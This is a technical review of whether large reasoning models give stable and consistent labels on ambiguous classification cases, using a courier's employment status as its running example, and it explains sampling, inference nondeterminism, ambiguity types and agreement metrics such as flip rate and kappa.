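# Consistency and stability of large reasoning models' judgements on ambiguous classification tasks

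## Reasoning models and classification when the facts are unclear

A large reasoning model is a language model given extra training to write a long chain of reasoning before its answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. Developers built these models mainly for mathematics and programming, where an answer is right or wrong. People now also use them for classification, which means putting a case into one of a fixed set of categories. Examples include deciding who was at fault in a collision, whether a contract clause is lawful, or which diagnosis code fits a patient's notes. Some of these cases are ambiguous, meaning that more than one label is defensible given the stated facts and the category definitions.

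The running example is an ambiguous case about a courier who delivers parcels for a company. She sets her own hours, but she must wear the company's uniform and may not send a substitute. Her control over her hours suggests that she is an independent contractor, while the uniform and the ban on substitutes suggest that she is an employee, and the description leaves open how much each fact should weigh. In many countries, her holiday pay and protection from dismissal depend on the classification. Anyone who lets a model make it will want to know, at a minimum, whether the model would give the same answer if asked again.

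### How a model arrives at a label

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that flattens the distribution when high and sharpens it when low. The software draws one token at random with these weights, adds it to the text and repeats. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token, so the output should in principle never vary. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) qualifies this with "at least theoretically", and in practice the output can still vary.

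Suppose a model answers the courier question with a single word, and at $T = 1$ "contractor" has a probability of 55% and "employee" 45%. A hundred requests will split roughly 55 to 45. At $T = 0.5$ the split is about 60 to 40, and at temperature 0 every request returns "contractor", which hides the near-tie in the model's underlying probabilities.

In a reasoning model a long text comes between the question and the label. This text is the reasoning trace. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, studied the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and found a regular structure. A trace defines the problem, breaks it down and reaches an interim answer, then re-examines that answer, often several times, before the final one. A trace about the courier might settle on "employee" because of the ban on substitutes, start a new paragraph with "wait", and go back to her hours. Every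 word of this becomes input for the words after it. With $x$ for the case, $t$ for a trace and $y$ for a label, the probability of a label is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_t P(t \mid x)\,P(y \mid t, x)$$

A trace that reaches a verdict usually determines the final answer, so $P(y \mid t, x)$ tends to be near 0 or 1. The uncertainty is then in the first factor, and the probability of answering "employee" depends mainly on the total probability of the traces that end in that verdict.

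### How developers train reasoning models

DeepSeek published its training procedure (though not its data), which makes R1 the standard example. As Marjanović and colleagues describe it, the work began with DeepSeek-V3-base, an ordinary language model. DeepSeek first produced a trial model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone: the model generates attempts at a problem, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. The score depended only on whether the answer was correct and the format right. Responses grew longer as training went on, and the model began to go back over its own earlier text, often after a "wait" or an "alternatively". R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and switched between languages, so DeepSeek built R1 itself in four further stages:

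1. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples, on a collection of reasoning texts that included filtered and corrected output from R1-Zero.
2. Reinforcement learning as before, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. A fresh start from DeepSeek-V3-base, with supervised fine-tuning on about 600,000 reasoning examples generated by the stage-two model and 200,000 examples of other kinds.
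4. A last round of reinforcement learning on a wide mix of prompts, partly for safety.

Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning is now the dominant way to train large reasoning models, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026).

The courier case does not fit easily into this scheme. In R1's final stage, fixed rules could score the mathematics, code and logic problems because those have checkable answers. For general prompts, the score came from a learned reward model, a second network that estimates how good a response is. None of the stages, as described, rewards a model for giving an unclear case the same label twice, so any stability on such cases would be a by-product of training.

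### Switching reasoning on, off, up and down

Most providers let users set the reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before answering. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", and the available levels vary by model. Anthropic's run from "low" to "max", and some of its models also have a separate on/off switch. For the Gemini 3 models, Google Cloud's *Thinking* documentation lists levels from "minimal" to "high"; older Gemini models take a budget in tokens instead.

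The strongest models increasingly don't allow reasoning to be turned off. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject the "none" setting. According to Anthropic's *Thinking* documentation, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 reject any request to turn reasoning off, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 still accepts one at "high" effort or below. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has no off setting either. Testers therefore can't use the cleanest method for learning how reasoning affects a label on these flagship models, which is a same-weights comparison where one model runs with reasoning on and off and nothing else changes. They can only compare more reasoning with less.

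Leaving reasoning on does not guarantee a trace either. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks at "low" effort, and Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* describes responses without reasoning as normal in the default adaptive mode. In a batch of a thousand courier cases, some labels may therefore follow a long trace and others none. A tester should log which labels had a trace, because a single average would hide any difference between the two groups.

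OpenAI's interface does not return a model's reasoning text, and Anthropic's returns at most a summary written by a different model. A tester who wants to read the raw reasoning behind a changed verdict needs an open model such as DeepSeek-R1.

### Why two identical requests can get different labels

Random sampling is the obvious cause, and setting the temperature to 0 is the obvious remedy, but many reasoning models no longer allow it. Anthropic's recent models, from Claude Opus 4.7 on, return an error for any temperature other than the default, and under the newest version of its interface, dated October 21, 2026, every model rejects a request that sets a temperature at all. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* guide allows temperature settings and log probabilities only when reasoning effort is "none". Log probabilities would show a 55-to-45 split directly. Without them, a tester can see the split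 only by repeating the request many times.

These rules also make it easy to compare the two modes unfairly. If a tester runs GPT-5.2 at temperature 0 without reasoning and at the default temperature with reasoning, some of the extra variation in the reasoning runs will come from the higher sampling temperature.

Outputs vary even where temperature 0 is available. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$. A busy server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The same prompt can therefore produce very slightly different token scores. If two tokens are almost tied, this can swap their order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the model is then continuing a different text.

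*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives the clearest demonstration that the same prompt can produce different outputs at temperature 0. The company sent one prompt about Richard Feynman to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at that setting, with reasoning off, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the engineers replaced the low-level routines with ones that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical throughout. In a separate speed test, the fix increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

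Batching is one reason identical requests can produce different outputs. Another is the reuse of stored results from earlier computation, which is a common way to save time. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports experiments that sent each request alone so that batches could not vary. Outputs still differed when the server reused stored results, and matched token for token once the experimenters disabled that storage.

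Reasoning models may be more exposed to this than ordinary models. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested two reasoning models and two ordinary ones at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of graphics processor type, processor count and batch size. With the usual 16-bit numbers, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, compared with under 2 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model of similar size. The length of the reasoning model's answer to a single problem varied by about 9,000 tokens, compared with about 200 for the ordinary model. Nearly all of the variation disappeared with 32-bit numbers. In one example, the probabilities for the next word were 50% for "know" and 44% for "have" on one set-up, while on another "have" was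 ahead by a hundredth of a percentage point. Such near-ties were common in the reasoning models' output.

The headline figure of 9 points comes from AIME'24, which has only 30 problems, so it amounts to fewer than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the two models' standard deviations were 1.0 and 0.8. The study also compared different models rather than one model with its reasoning on and off, so it can't isolate the effect of reasoning. The direction of the result is still plausible, because *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that numerical noise matters least when token probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and when answers are short. A one-word label on a clear case meets both conditions, while a long trace about an ambiguous case may meet neither. For example, if each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of flipping, a one-token answer would almost never change, but a 5,000-token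 trace would diverge somewhere in about 39% of runs.

But two reasoning traces can diverge at token 103 and still both end with the label "employee". Thinking Machines Lab counted distinct texts, and Yuan and colleagues measured mathematics and coding scores, so neither result shows how often unclear cases change category.

The remaining cause is that the model itself may have changed. Providers update their systems, sometimes without notice, and Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, lists these silent updates among the reasons why studies fail to replicate. A model's name may not identify a fixed version either. OpenAI documents that requests to "gpt-5.6" go to a model called gpt-5.6-sol, and a provider can later point such an alias to a different model. Running an open model on one's own machines removes this risk, but *Stochastic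 CHAOS* (2026) notes that a new graphics processor, driver or software library can still alter outputs, even with a fixed random seed. Lin advises recording the provider, the exact model version, the query date and all settings. Without these records, a tester can learn very little from seeing a model classify a courier as a contractor in March and as an employee in June.

### Accuracy, stability, consistency and calibration

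People who call a classifier "reliable" may mean any of four properties, and a model can have one without the others.

Accuracy is agreement with a reference label. If the tester uses a tribunal's ruling that the courier is an employee as the reference, then "employee" is the accurate answer.

A model is stable if it gives the same case the same label when the prompt is rerun, reworded or laid out differently but nothing relevant has changed. For example, a model is unstable if it labels a worker "employee" in one run and "contractor" in the next, from the same description.

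Consistency concerns different but related cases, and asks whether the judgements fit together. Imagine a second courier who differs from the first only in that the company fixes her hours. That fact can only strengthen the case for employment. A model that labels the first courier an employee and the second a contractor is inconsistent, even if it repeats both labels perfectly on every run. (Usage varies here. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, for example, measures "answer consistency" over repeated runs, which is stability in the present sense.)

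Calibration is the match between confidence and outcomes. When a well-calibrated model reports 80% confidence in "employee" for a group of couriers, about 80% of them are employees according to the reference.

A classifier can be perfectly stable and mostly wrong. If tribunals have found 70 out of 100 couriers to be employees, a classifier that labels every courier a "contractor" scores 100% on stability and 30% on accuracy, and repeated runs will not reveal the problem. Lin therefore asks for evidence that a text classifier meant for repeated use produces repeatable results and that those results agree with human coders or some other accepted standard.

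Accuracy is much harder to establish in ambiguous cases. Checking whether two labels match is still simple, but the reference label is only one of several defensible choices, and another tribunal might have ruled differently. This makes it tempting to report stability, which is easy to measure, and let readers mistake it for accuracy.

### Two expectations about deliberation

Deliberation might be expected to anchor the verdict in the facts. A model that has to go through the hours, the uniform and the ban on substitutes before it answers should weigh much the same considerations every time, and depend less on which word it happens to generate first. OpenAI's documentation says, more generally, that reasoning helps a model "recover from ambiguity", though it also lists classification among the common uses for the "none" setting. Some of the research that Hu and colleagues survey is consistent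 with this expectation. Reinforcement learning appears to narrow the variety of answers a model gives, and re-examination inside a trace mostly confirms the earlier reasoning and rarely changes the final output. But if later paragraphs seldom overturn the first verdict in a trace, they also seldom correct it, so any variation in that verdict from run to run will carry through to the label.

Deliberation could also make the model's judgements less consistent. The courier's case has reasonable arguments on both sides. A trace that happens to start with her uniform may lead to "employee", while one that starts with her hours may lead to "contractor", and either may sound more certain as it gets longer. Marjanović and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 tends to return repeatedly to formulations it has already covered, which they call rumination, and that accuracy falls once a trace exceeds a length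 that varies by problem. Their evidence on length comes from mathematics, so it is at best suggestive about cases that have no single right answer.

In terms of the formula above, the disagreement is about whether the probable traces for an unclear case mostly end at one label or split between two. Neither result would show whether the label is right. If every trace ends at "contractor" but the tribunal ruled "employee", reasoning has made the model more stable without making it more accurate.

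## Choosing ambiguous cases and deciding what should stay the same

A stability test needs a set of ambiguous cases and a decision about what the model should do with each one. That decision depends on why the case is ambiguous. The courier's case could be ambiguous because a fact is missing, the category boundary is vague or the standard is contested.

### Missing facts, vague boundaries and contested standards

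The description of the courier does not mention who pays when her van breaks down. If the answer would settle her status, the case is missing a fact, and the model should ask for it. If it can't ask, it should abstain and name that fact, because any label would be a guess. *The Function of Vagueness in Law* credits the philosopher Roy Sorensen with the point that some cases are borderline only because of limits on what we can find out.

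Other cases remain ambiguous even when all the facts are known. Suppose the tester adds every fact about the courier's work, and her status depends on whether the company "controls" her. Control comes in degrees, with no sharp cutoff. *Vagueness Inconsistency Interpretation* (2023) argues that in such cases, even a perfect understanding of a legal text and complete knowledge of the facts would not determine the answer. Since more facts would not help, a good response applies a stated convention, such as "where the signs of control are evenly balanced, treat the worker as an employee", and makes clear that it has done so. Marmor (2004), in *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*, describes a convention of this type in criminal law, the rule of leniency, under which courts treat an act as outside an offence unless it falls well within the definition. He adds that such conventions are vague too,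 since it can be unclear where the borderline cases begin.

A standard is contested when people disagree about which test to apply. The US Department of Labor has changed its own test for workers like the courier more than once. Its 2021 rule gave extra weight to two "core" factors, control over the work and the worker's opportunity for profit or loss. The Department later objected that this rule limited the facts that could count. JD Supra's *The Regulatory Pendulum of Independent Contractors* explains that the 2024 replacement weighed six factors together. In February 2026 the Department proposed going back to the two core factors, and it says the final rule takes effect on January 22, 2027. A test prompt that asks for the courier's status "under the Department's current rule" will therefore refer to a different standard in February 2027 than in December 2026. If the prompt names no standard,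 a good response reports the disagreement and gives the label under each test. Naming the standard in the prompt removes this source of ambiguity, though the boundary may still be vague.

The distinction also affects how people resolve their disagreements. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn et al., 2026) describes earlier work by Chen and Zhang that separated an individual's uncertainty about an item from disagreement between individuals. Adding context reduced the uncertainty and deliberation reduced the disagreement, but applying one remedy to every item tended to improve one at the expense of the other. It therefore makes sense to ask human labellers why they found a case hard, as well as which label they chose.

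### One label or a distribution of labels

One view is that an unclear case should get the same single label every time. Courts have a maxim for this, "treat like cases alike". Marmor points out that the maxim matters only when the reasons leave a case open, because otherwise the reasons alone would produce matching rulings. He imagines an armed robbery for which any sentence from 8 to 12 years would be proportionate. One robber gets 10 years, and another, whose crime was the same in every relevant respect, gets 12. The second robber can't complain that 12 years is too harsh in itself, but he may reasonably suspect that the judge was prejudiced. Uniform rulings reduce that suspicion and help people predict the law.

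Marmor is sceptical of the maxim. He thinks published reasons and appeals may protect against bias better than uniformity does, and that a prejudiced judge can nearly always find some difference between two cases. He also thinks predictability matters more for taxes than for prison terms, because people are entitled to plan around a tax. Johnson and Jordan (2025) formalise the maxim in *Should Like Cases Be Decided Alike?* and find that it settles far more cases than its supporters would want.

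The argument for a single label seems stronger for the courier than for the robber, because companies and couriers plan around her status much as they plan around a tax. A model that classifies thousands of workers also lacks the appeals and public scrutiny that Marmor would rather rely on, unless the organisation using it adds them.

The alternative is to treat the division among people as the answer. If 60% of employment lawyers would call the courier an employee, a bare "employee" hides the other 40%. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write this target as

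$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

where $P_M$ is the model's distribution over answers $y$ to a question $x$, and $P_H$ is the distribution among people in a reference group $g$. The group has to be explicit. Suppose 80% of union lawyers and 20% of company lawyers would say "employee", and the model predicts these figures the wrong way round. With equal numbers in each group, it matches the combined 50% exactly and is wrong by 60 percentage points about both. Wu and Bodhwani also describe a looser target, Overton pluralism, which requires only that the model cover the range of views people actually support. That suits a contested standard, where the useful information is often which positions exist.

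If the model meets the distribution target by varying its label from run to run, it will treat identical cases differently by chance. Out of ten couriers with identical facts, it would label about six as employees and four as contractors. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) makes the general point that no single user experiences a match across all outputs. A model can avoid this random labelling by stating the percentages in its answer.

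A single label fits when someone has to act on the result, such as a payroll department that must either withhold tax or not. A distribution is suited to informing a person's judgement, for example by forecasting how a panel would vote or flagging a case for review. An organisation can also use both, so that the model outputs "60% employee" and a written convention determines the decision.

The choice of target determines what should stay the same between runs. For a single-label target, the label should stay the same. For a distribution target, the reported percentages should stay within a tolerance that the tester sets in advance. If the model's estimate that the courier is an "employee" falls from 55% to 45%, the most likely label flips although the estimate has barely changed. A drop from 95% to 55% is much more worrying, even though the label stays the same. For a case with a missing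 fact, the model should ask for the same fact each time.

### Finding ambiguous cases without using the tested model

The most direct evidence of ambiguity is that several people label the same case and disagree. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026), which studies images, measures the disagreement with normalised entropy:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

$K$ is the number of possible labels and $p_i$ is the share of people who chose label $i$. Unanimity gives 0 and an even split gives 1. If ten lawyers split 6 to 4 on the courier, the score is 0.97, and a 9-to-1 split gives 0.47.

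A few labels per case are not enough to tell whether it is ambiguous. If people are evenly divided on a case, five labellers will all agree about 6% of the time. On a clear case where one person in ten picks the wrong label through carelessness, at least two of five labellers will pick it about 8% of the time, so a large pool of clear cases will contain many that look ambiguous. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) collected 25 to 30 judgements for each of 210 items, in which people rated from 0 to 100 how likely one event was to follow from another. When 30 new participants rated a sample of 30 items, the average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the originals, which is good evidence that the variation between people was a real property of the items.

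People who know employment law should label the courier case, since laypeople might disagree only because they don't know the law. Experts cost more, so a tester will usually get fewer labels per case. That makes it more important to record the experts' reasons, which can show whether a 3-to-2 split reflects two serious readings or one oversight.

Where the categories come from a written rule, a tester can also measure how far readers of the rule diverge on concrete cases. Dong and colleagues propose a score for this called DELTA. Each rater answers two yes-or-no questions about a case: does the policy permit it, and does the policy prohibit it? With answers $q$ and $q'$ coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, the rater's judgement is $x = (q + 1 - q')/2$. Someone who answers no to both, because the policy doesn't seem to address the case, gets 0.5. If $\bar{x}$ is the average over $\ell$ raters,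 the disagreement on that case is

$$d = 4\bar{x}(1-\bar{x}) = \frac{4}{\ell}\sum_{k=1}^{\ell} x_k(1-x_k) + 4s^2$$

where $s^2$ is the variance between raters. The average of $d$ over all the cases is the policy's ambiguity score.

The two terms on the right help show why a case is ambiguous. Suppose 30 raters read a rule about employment and are asked whether it makes the courier an employee and whether it rules that out. If half are sure that it makes her one and half are sure that it doesn't, $d$ is 1 and all of it comes from the variance term, which suggests that the rule has competing readings. If all 30 find that the rule doesn't settle the matter, $d$ is again 1, but all of it comes from the other term, which measures indecision within each rater. This suggests that the rule or the description leaves something out.

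Dong and colleagues also automate the method, using language models to write the cases and simulate the raters. They compared the automated scores with human ones on 20 university speech policies, with 30 people applying each policy to 20 real campus controversies. The rank correlation was moderate, at 0.48, and was measured in only one domain. Simulated raters might be adequate for a first pass through a large pool of cases, but they are a poor substitute for human labels in the final selection, particularly if they run on the model under test.

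### Why the tested model should not choose its own cases

A cheaper method is to run the model several times and keep the cases on which its labels differ, but this biases later comparisons between the mode used for selection and any other. Suppose that, out of 1,000 cases, the model's label is a coin toss on 100 with reasoning off and on a different 100 with reasoning on, and is fixed on the rest in each mode. The two modes are equally stable. A tester who runs each case twice with reasoning off and keeps those whose labels differ will have about 50 cases, all from the first 100. If the tester then runs those 50 twice more in each mode, the labels will differ on about half of them with reasoning off and on none with reasoning on. Reasoning will seem to have removed the instability, whereas selecting with reasoning on would have led to the opposite conclusion.

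In practice the two sets of unstable cases would overlap, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Choosing cases by disagreement among several models has the same problem if any of those models is also being compared. A study of moral verdicts, discussed under rewording, stratified its cases by model disagreement. Model disagreement is still useful when the aim is to find weak definitions rather than to rank models. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses it to decide which parts of a labelling guide experts should revise.

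Selecting by human labels affects the overall result, though it does not favour one mode in this way. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested how well models predict the answers of particular demographic groups, using the questions on which the groups differed most. They warn that the drop in performance they found is probably an upper bound. A tester should therefore publish the selection rule and include some clear cases, so that readers can see whether a model is unstable in general or only where people are divided.

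### Does reasoning bring models closer to the way people divide?

Several teams have tested whether reasoning helps models predict human label variation, meaning stable differences between people's labels. Their results conflict, largely because the teams compared different things.

The most negative result comes from Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*. They used five datasets covering hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies, and asked models with 8 to 671 billion parameters what share of people would choose a label. They compared DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models in its family with non-reasoning models built on the same base. The reasoning models came closer to the actual split in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons on cases where human labellers were closely divided, compared with 62% on randomly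 chosen cases. Because human votes defined the divided cases, the selection did not favour either type of model.

The reasoning models and the ordinary models had different weights because they had been trained differently. When prompted to reason step by step, the ordinary models beat their own direct answers on the divided cases in 70% of comparisons. The averages further complicate the headline figure, because without examples in the prompt the reasoning models beat direct answers on four of the five datasets. On one of those four, the chatbot preferences, the predicted share was off by an average of 27 percentage points for ordinary models answering directly, 24 for the reasoning models and 20 for ordinary models reasoning step by step. With examples in the prompt, direct answers did better on four of the five datasets. Ni and colleagues suggest that the losses may come from training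 on problems with one correct answer, more than from reasoning as such. They read 40 cases on which DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart gave different predictions, and in 85% of them the reasoning model had concentrated on the labelling guidelines, as if everyone would apply them identically.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, kept the weights fixed and got a more favourable result. They compared the probabilities that seven open reasoning models gave to the possible answers before any reasoning and after a full trace. The cases came from three sets of language questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had 100 human labels. After reasoning, the model's distribution was closer to the human one in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy did not always improve. On one dataset, a Qwen3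 model's agreement with the reference label fell from 69% to 64% while its distribution moved closer to the human one.

The team then gave each model traces written by the others, to test which parts of the distribution the reasoning controls. The trace almost completely determined the top label. On the same dataset, the choice of trace accounted for over 99% of the variation in accuracy, and the model reading it for almost none. The trace accounted for about 9% of the variation in distance to the human distribution, and the model for 83%. For the ranking of the labels, the figures were 13% and 71%. If the courier's case had a third category, such as "agency worker", the trace would determine which label came first, while the probabilities of the other two would depend mostly on the model.

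These percentages describe differences between combinations of trace and model, so they don't mean that reasoning leaves the lower-ranked labels unchanged. Nearly every trace brought nearly every model closer to people's judgements, whichever model wrote the trace. The method also measures probabilities after a given trace, the factor $P(y \mid t, x)$ in the earlier formula, so it misses any variation from the model writing a different trace on another run.

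Other comparisons within one model found small effects. Hu and colleagues' SimBench tests cover 20 datasets of human answers. A model scores 0 if its prediction is no better than giving every answer an equal share, and 100 if it matches the human answers perfectly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.8 without reasoning and 39.5 with it, and o4-mini scored 27.8 at low reasoning effort and 29.0 at high. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) had three models predict individual survey answers with reasoning on and off. Accuracy barely changed, but the spread of Gemma 4's predictions rose from 0.83 to 0.93 of the spread in the real answers. Kamath and colleagues compared low and high effort on 30 of their items and found no significant change in any model's median rating. All eight reasoning models they tested rarely gave ratings near the middle of the scale, and the models' answers over 30 runs almost never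 varied as much as people's did.

A tester therefore shouldn't estimate human disagreement from how often a model changes its label. Ni and colleagues found that, on divided cases, percentages stated by the model were better estimates than percentages counted from ten sampled labels in 98% of comparisons. Counting labels was better only for predicting which label the majority chose. Averaging several stated distributions helps a little more. In *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025) had the reasoning model Qwen3-32B predict the human distribution ten times per case on four datasets. The average of the ten was 8 to 9% closer to the human labels than a single prediction. They also tried keeping only the prediction whose reasoning another model had scored highest. This method works well in mathematics, but here it brought almost no improvement.

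## Measuring whether a model repeats its own label

To measure a model's own stability directly, a tester sends it the same case several times, changing nothing, and counts how often the label differs. These counts are a poor estimate of how people disagree. Testers need this number as a baseline when they later change the wording or layout, because some labels would have changed anyway.

### Running the same case repeatedly

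Before the first run, the tester fixes the exact model version, the full prompt, the order of the categories, the reasoning effort and the temperature, since each could affect the label. Each run starts a new conversation so that the model doesn't see its earlier verdicts. The tester should also prevent the provider from returning saved answers to repeated requests, which would make the model look more stable than it is. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) did not block saved answers, so it treats its measured flip rates as lower bounds.

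If all the runs of one condition happen on Monday and all the runs of another on Tuesday, a fault on the provider's servers on either day will look like an effect of the condition. Alternating the conditions and spreading the runs over several days reduces this risk. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) estimated its noise from two runs, and 221 of 4,116 combinations of model and query (5.4%) flipped between them. The paper warns that two runs are too few to distinguish a bad period during one of them from ordinary noise.

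Some runs will produce no usable label. In one of Ayyagari's pilots, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses had no readable verdict, apparently because the output repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Requiring a fixed output format almost eliminated the problem. A tester should report unreadable answers separately, because traces may reach the limit more often on hard cases, and dropping those cases would make the model look more stable than it is.

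### Agreement, flip rate and entropy

Suppose the tester runs a case $n$ times and label $k$ comes up $n_k$ times. The pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of runs that have the same label:

$$A = \frac{\sum_k n_k(n_k-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose ten runs of the courier case give 7 "employee" labels and 3 "contractor" labels. Ten runs make 45 pairs. Both labels are "employee" in 21 pairs and "contractor" in 3, so the share of pairs that agree is $A = 24/45 = 0.53$. The flip rate is $1 - A$, or 0.47, so two of these runs picked at random disagree almost half the time. The average flip rate over all the cases in the set is the noise floor.

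Normalised entropy, used earlier to measure disagreement between people, also works for repeated runs, with $n_k/n$ replacing the share of people who chose a label. The courier's 7-to-3 split scores 0.88. With two labels and a fixed number of runs, entropy ranks cases in the same order as the flip rate, so it adds little. It is more useful with several categories, where it shows how widely the labels spread. With few runs, entropy comes out too low on average, whereas pairwise agreement has no such bias.

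Published figures often use other definitions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines the flip rate as the share of runs outside the majority, which for the courier is 0.30 instead of 0.47. Many studies report the share of cases that got the same label in every run. For a yes/no label and three runs, two of the three pairs disagree in every 2-to-1 split, so the pairwise flip rate is two thirds of the share of cases with a split. If 90% of cases were unanimous, the pairwise flip rate was 6.7%.

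### Kappa and its trap

Two runs can agree a lot simply because one label is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k q_{1k}\,q_{2k}$$

Here $q_{1k}$ is the share of cases with label $k$ in the first run and $q_{2k}$ the share in the second. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa covers three or more runs. For it, $p_o$ is the average of $A$ over all cases, and $p_e = \sum_k q_k^2$, where $q_k$ is the overall share of label $k$.

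Correcting for chance agreement can be misleading when one label dominates. Suppose a tester runs 100 cases twice. The model answers "yes" both times on 90 and "no" both times on 2, and the other 8 flip, 4 in each direction. Agreement is 0.92. Each run has 94 "yes" labels, so chance agreement is $0.94^2 + 0.06^2 = 0.887$, and kappa is only 0.29. If the 92 stable cases had instead been 46 "yes" and 46 "no", kappa would have been 0.84, even though the model would still have flipped on 8 cases.

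*Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports results from ten runs of a system that answers questions about research papers. Average agreement between raters was 0.92 on whether a data repository was available and 0.69 on whether a paper cited its data, but Fleiss' kappa was lower for the first question (0.36) than for the second (0.49).

Kappa is particularly awkward for a test set of ambiguous cases. If the model labels every case "employee" with 70% probability, the expected agreement between two runs is 0.58, the same as the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is then about zero, as it would be if the probability were 95% for every case. This is because kappa measures how well the runs distinguish one case from another, and in these examples every case has the same label probability. If every case gets the same label in every run,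 the formula divides zero by zero. A tester should therefore treat the flip rate as the main result and report kappa only alongside the share of each label.

### How many runs

Published work commonly uses three runs, but that is too few to judge whether a model's label for a single case is stable. Suppose a model gives one label 90% of the time and another 10%. The chance that three runs all match is $0.9^3 + 0.1^3$, or 73%, so a three-run test would count most such cases as stable. With ten runs, the chance of a full match falls to 35%, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing both labels. Because the share of unanimous cases falls as the number of runs rises, it can be compared between studies only if they used the same number of runs.

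If 7 out of 10 runs label the courier an "employee", a 95% confidence interval for the model's underlying rate extends from about 40% to 89%, so the tester can't be sure which label the model favours. With 35 out of 50, the interval is 56% to 81%. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026), which averages numerical scores instead of counting labels, checked this kind of convergence on one image scored 5,000 times. The uncertainty shrank with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

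Estimating the noise floor for a whole test set takes fewer runs per case, because the errors average out over cases. If 10% of 200 cases flip between two runs, the 95% margin of error is about ±4 percentage points. With ten runs per case, the 45 pairs of runs from each case are not independent, so the margin should come from resampling whole cases, a method called the bootstrap. *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (2026) is a good example of reporting because it gives the share of cases with three identical labels, a Fleiss' kappa with bootstrap intervals, and the range of each accuracy measure across runs.

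Recommendations for the number of runs differ because they serve different purposes. Ayyagari recommends at least five reruns when a model ranks other models' answers. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) calculated that nine runs are enough to detect a worrying amount of variation in a benchmark score, and used 30. For the typical model they tested, the width of the confidence interval fell from about 5 percentage points with three runs to 3.2 with ten and 1.9 with 30. Yagubyan needed 11 runs for the most common verdict to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time, and 15 runs on the least stable questions. For ambiguous classification, ten runs per case seems a sensible minimum, with 30 to 50 for any case whose individual result matters.

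### Using the noise floor

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, subtract the noise floor from the flip rate they measure after a change to the prompt:

$$\Delta_{\text{flip}} = P_{\text{flip}} - P_{\text{jitter}}$$

$P_{\text{jitter}}$ is the noise floor, estimated from three identical runs. If rewording a prompt changes 12% of labels and identical runs differ on 10%, the rewording accounts for the extra 2 percentage points.

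Subtracting the disagreement rate between repeated runs from the disagreement rate after rewording is fair only if both rates compare the same kinds of label. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of labelling each case in a set "employee". Two single runs will disagree on 42% of the cases, but a single run will disagree with the majority label of many runs on 30%. If a tester compares reworded single runs with majority labels and then subtracts the 42%, a rewording that has no effect will appear to improve stability by 12 percentage points.

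The excess can also understate a real change. If a rewording lowers the chance that the model labels the courier an "employee" from 70% to 30%, the model's usual verdict has reversed, but the flip rate rises only from 42% to 58%. It is safer to check the label shares for each case as well.

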